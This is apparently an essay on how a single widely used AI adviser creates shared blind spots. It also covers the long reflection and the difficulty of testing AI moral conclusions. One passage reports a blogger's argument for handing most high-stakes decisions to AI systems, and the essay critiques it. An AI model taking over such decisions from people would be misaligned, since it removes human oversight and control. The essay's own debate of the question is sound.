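Suppose five people each ask a different adviser, and each adviser independently misses a stake 20% of the time. All five advisers miss it in 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of cases. If the five people instead use one model that gives them all the same answer, all five miss the stake in 20% of cases.

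Each person still has a 20% chance of hearing nothing, so the average person is no worse off. But across 10,000 towns with five such people each, nobody would hear of the problem in about 3 towns with independent advisers, compared with 2,000 towns with the shared model.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Dietitians attend similar courses, so their omissions aren't independent, and a model's answers vary with the wording of the question. But a partly shared blind spot is enough to produce most of the effect. Suppose a model always misses one kind of stake, present in 10% of cases, and in the remaining cases misses the stake one time in nine, independently across users. Its overall miss rate is still 20%, but all five users miss the stake in about 10% of cases, roughly 300 times as often as with independent advisers.

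An AI adviser's scale strengthens the case for mentioning a consideration, because other advisers may not supply what it leaves out. Scale also supports Anthropic's argument that Claude should keep its verdicts to itself. Fisher and colleagues suggest that neutrality might come from a variety of AI systems with different biases, provided people know what those biases are. This variety would help with blind spots only if the systems overlooked different things. Models from rival companies may overlook the same things if the companies train them on much the same text and reward the same kinds of answer.

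### A long reflection

Shared omissions would do the most harm in decisions that nobody can reverse. *What is existential security?* summarizes a three-phase strategy for humanity that the philosopher Toby Ord proposes in *The Precipice* (2020). People would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a low level and keep it there. They would then take their time working out what kind of future would be best, and only after that try to achieve it. Ord calls the middle phase the Long Reflection, in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*.

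*Quotes about the long reflection* traces the idea partly to informal remarks the philosopher William MacAskill made in 2018. It describes a period of perhaps thousands of years, and gives whether to spread to the stars as an example of a decision that could wait until the period ends.

People will postpone a decision for moral reflection only if they recognize it as a moral one. If every adviser treated the settlement of other planets as a matter of engineering and launch costs, people might decide before anyone thought of waiting. The threshold for raising a moral issue should therefore be very low in such cases. If missing a moral stake is 999 times as bad as making a needless comment, the adviser should speak whenever the probability of such a stake is above 0.1%. The objection that people will tire of needless comments is weak here, because they make few decisions of this kind. But a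 low threshold doesn't help with a consideration the adviser can't recognize, and if everyone consults the same adviser, perhaps nobody else will raise it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would give AI a much larger role. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. These systems would sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is much better than locking in current values. The example of slavery supports the objection to locking in values, since a society that had done so in 1750 would have kept slavery.

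Testing an AI system's moral conclusions would be hard. Slaveholders testing a system in 1750 would have treated its conclusion that slavery was wrong as a fault. Testers today could make the same kind of mistake, or they could accept a malfunction as a moral discovery. They could ask the system for its reasons, but they would have to judge those reasons by the values they already had.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues more generally that any process of reflection is only a proxy for a person's true values, and by Goodhart's law a proxy becomes less reliable when people optimize hard for it. Even someone who sincerely wanted to be ethical, and became superintelligent by a process they approved of, might end up with bad values. Human reflection has the same problem, but people reflect slowly and disagree with one another, so they have more chances to notice mistakes than a fast system whose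 copies all agree.

A long reflection might also weaken the disagreement it needs. *the long reflection as the great stagnation* argues that a static society, with little war and limits on population, would put less competitive pressure on ideas. Shared advisers could reduce the variety of ideas further. *Justice After Identity* warns of a consensus that comes from the way developers align their models. Such a consensus could easily be mistaken for the successful end of a reflection. If people's moral abilities decline when they delegate their judgment, as critics of AI moral assistants fear, after a few generations there might be nobody who could distinguish that consensus from one reached through reflection.

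Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suggest a more modest division of work for today's democracies. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions but use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. In one project they review, a model wrote statements to represent participants' opinions, and 84% of participants said theirs captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". However, an accurate summary of what people think now will also leave out whatever they have overlooked.

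In a long reflection, the same division would let models collect objections, explain unfamiliar traditions and search for neglected considerations, while people made the decisions. This seems safer than letting models decide, but they would still influence the decisions. For example, a council might vote without AI help but consider only the questions that its members' AI assistants had raised.
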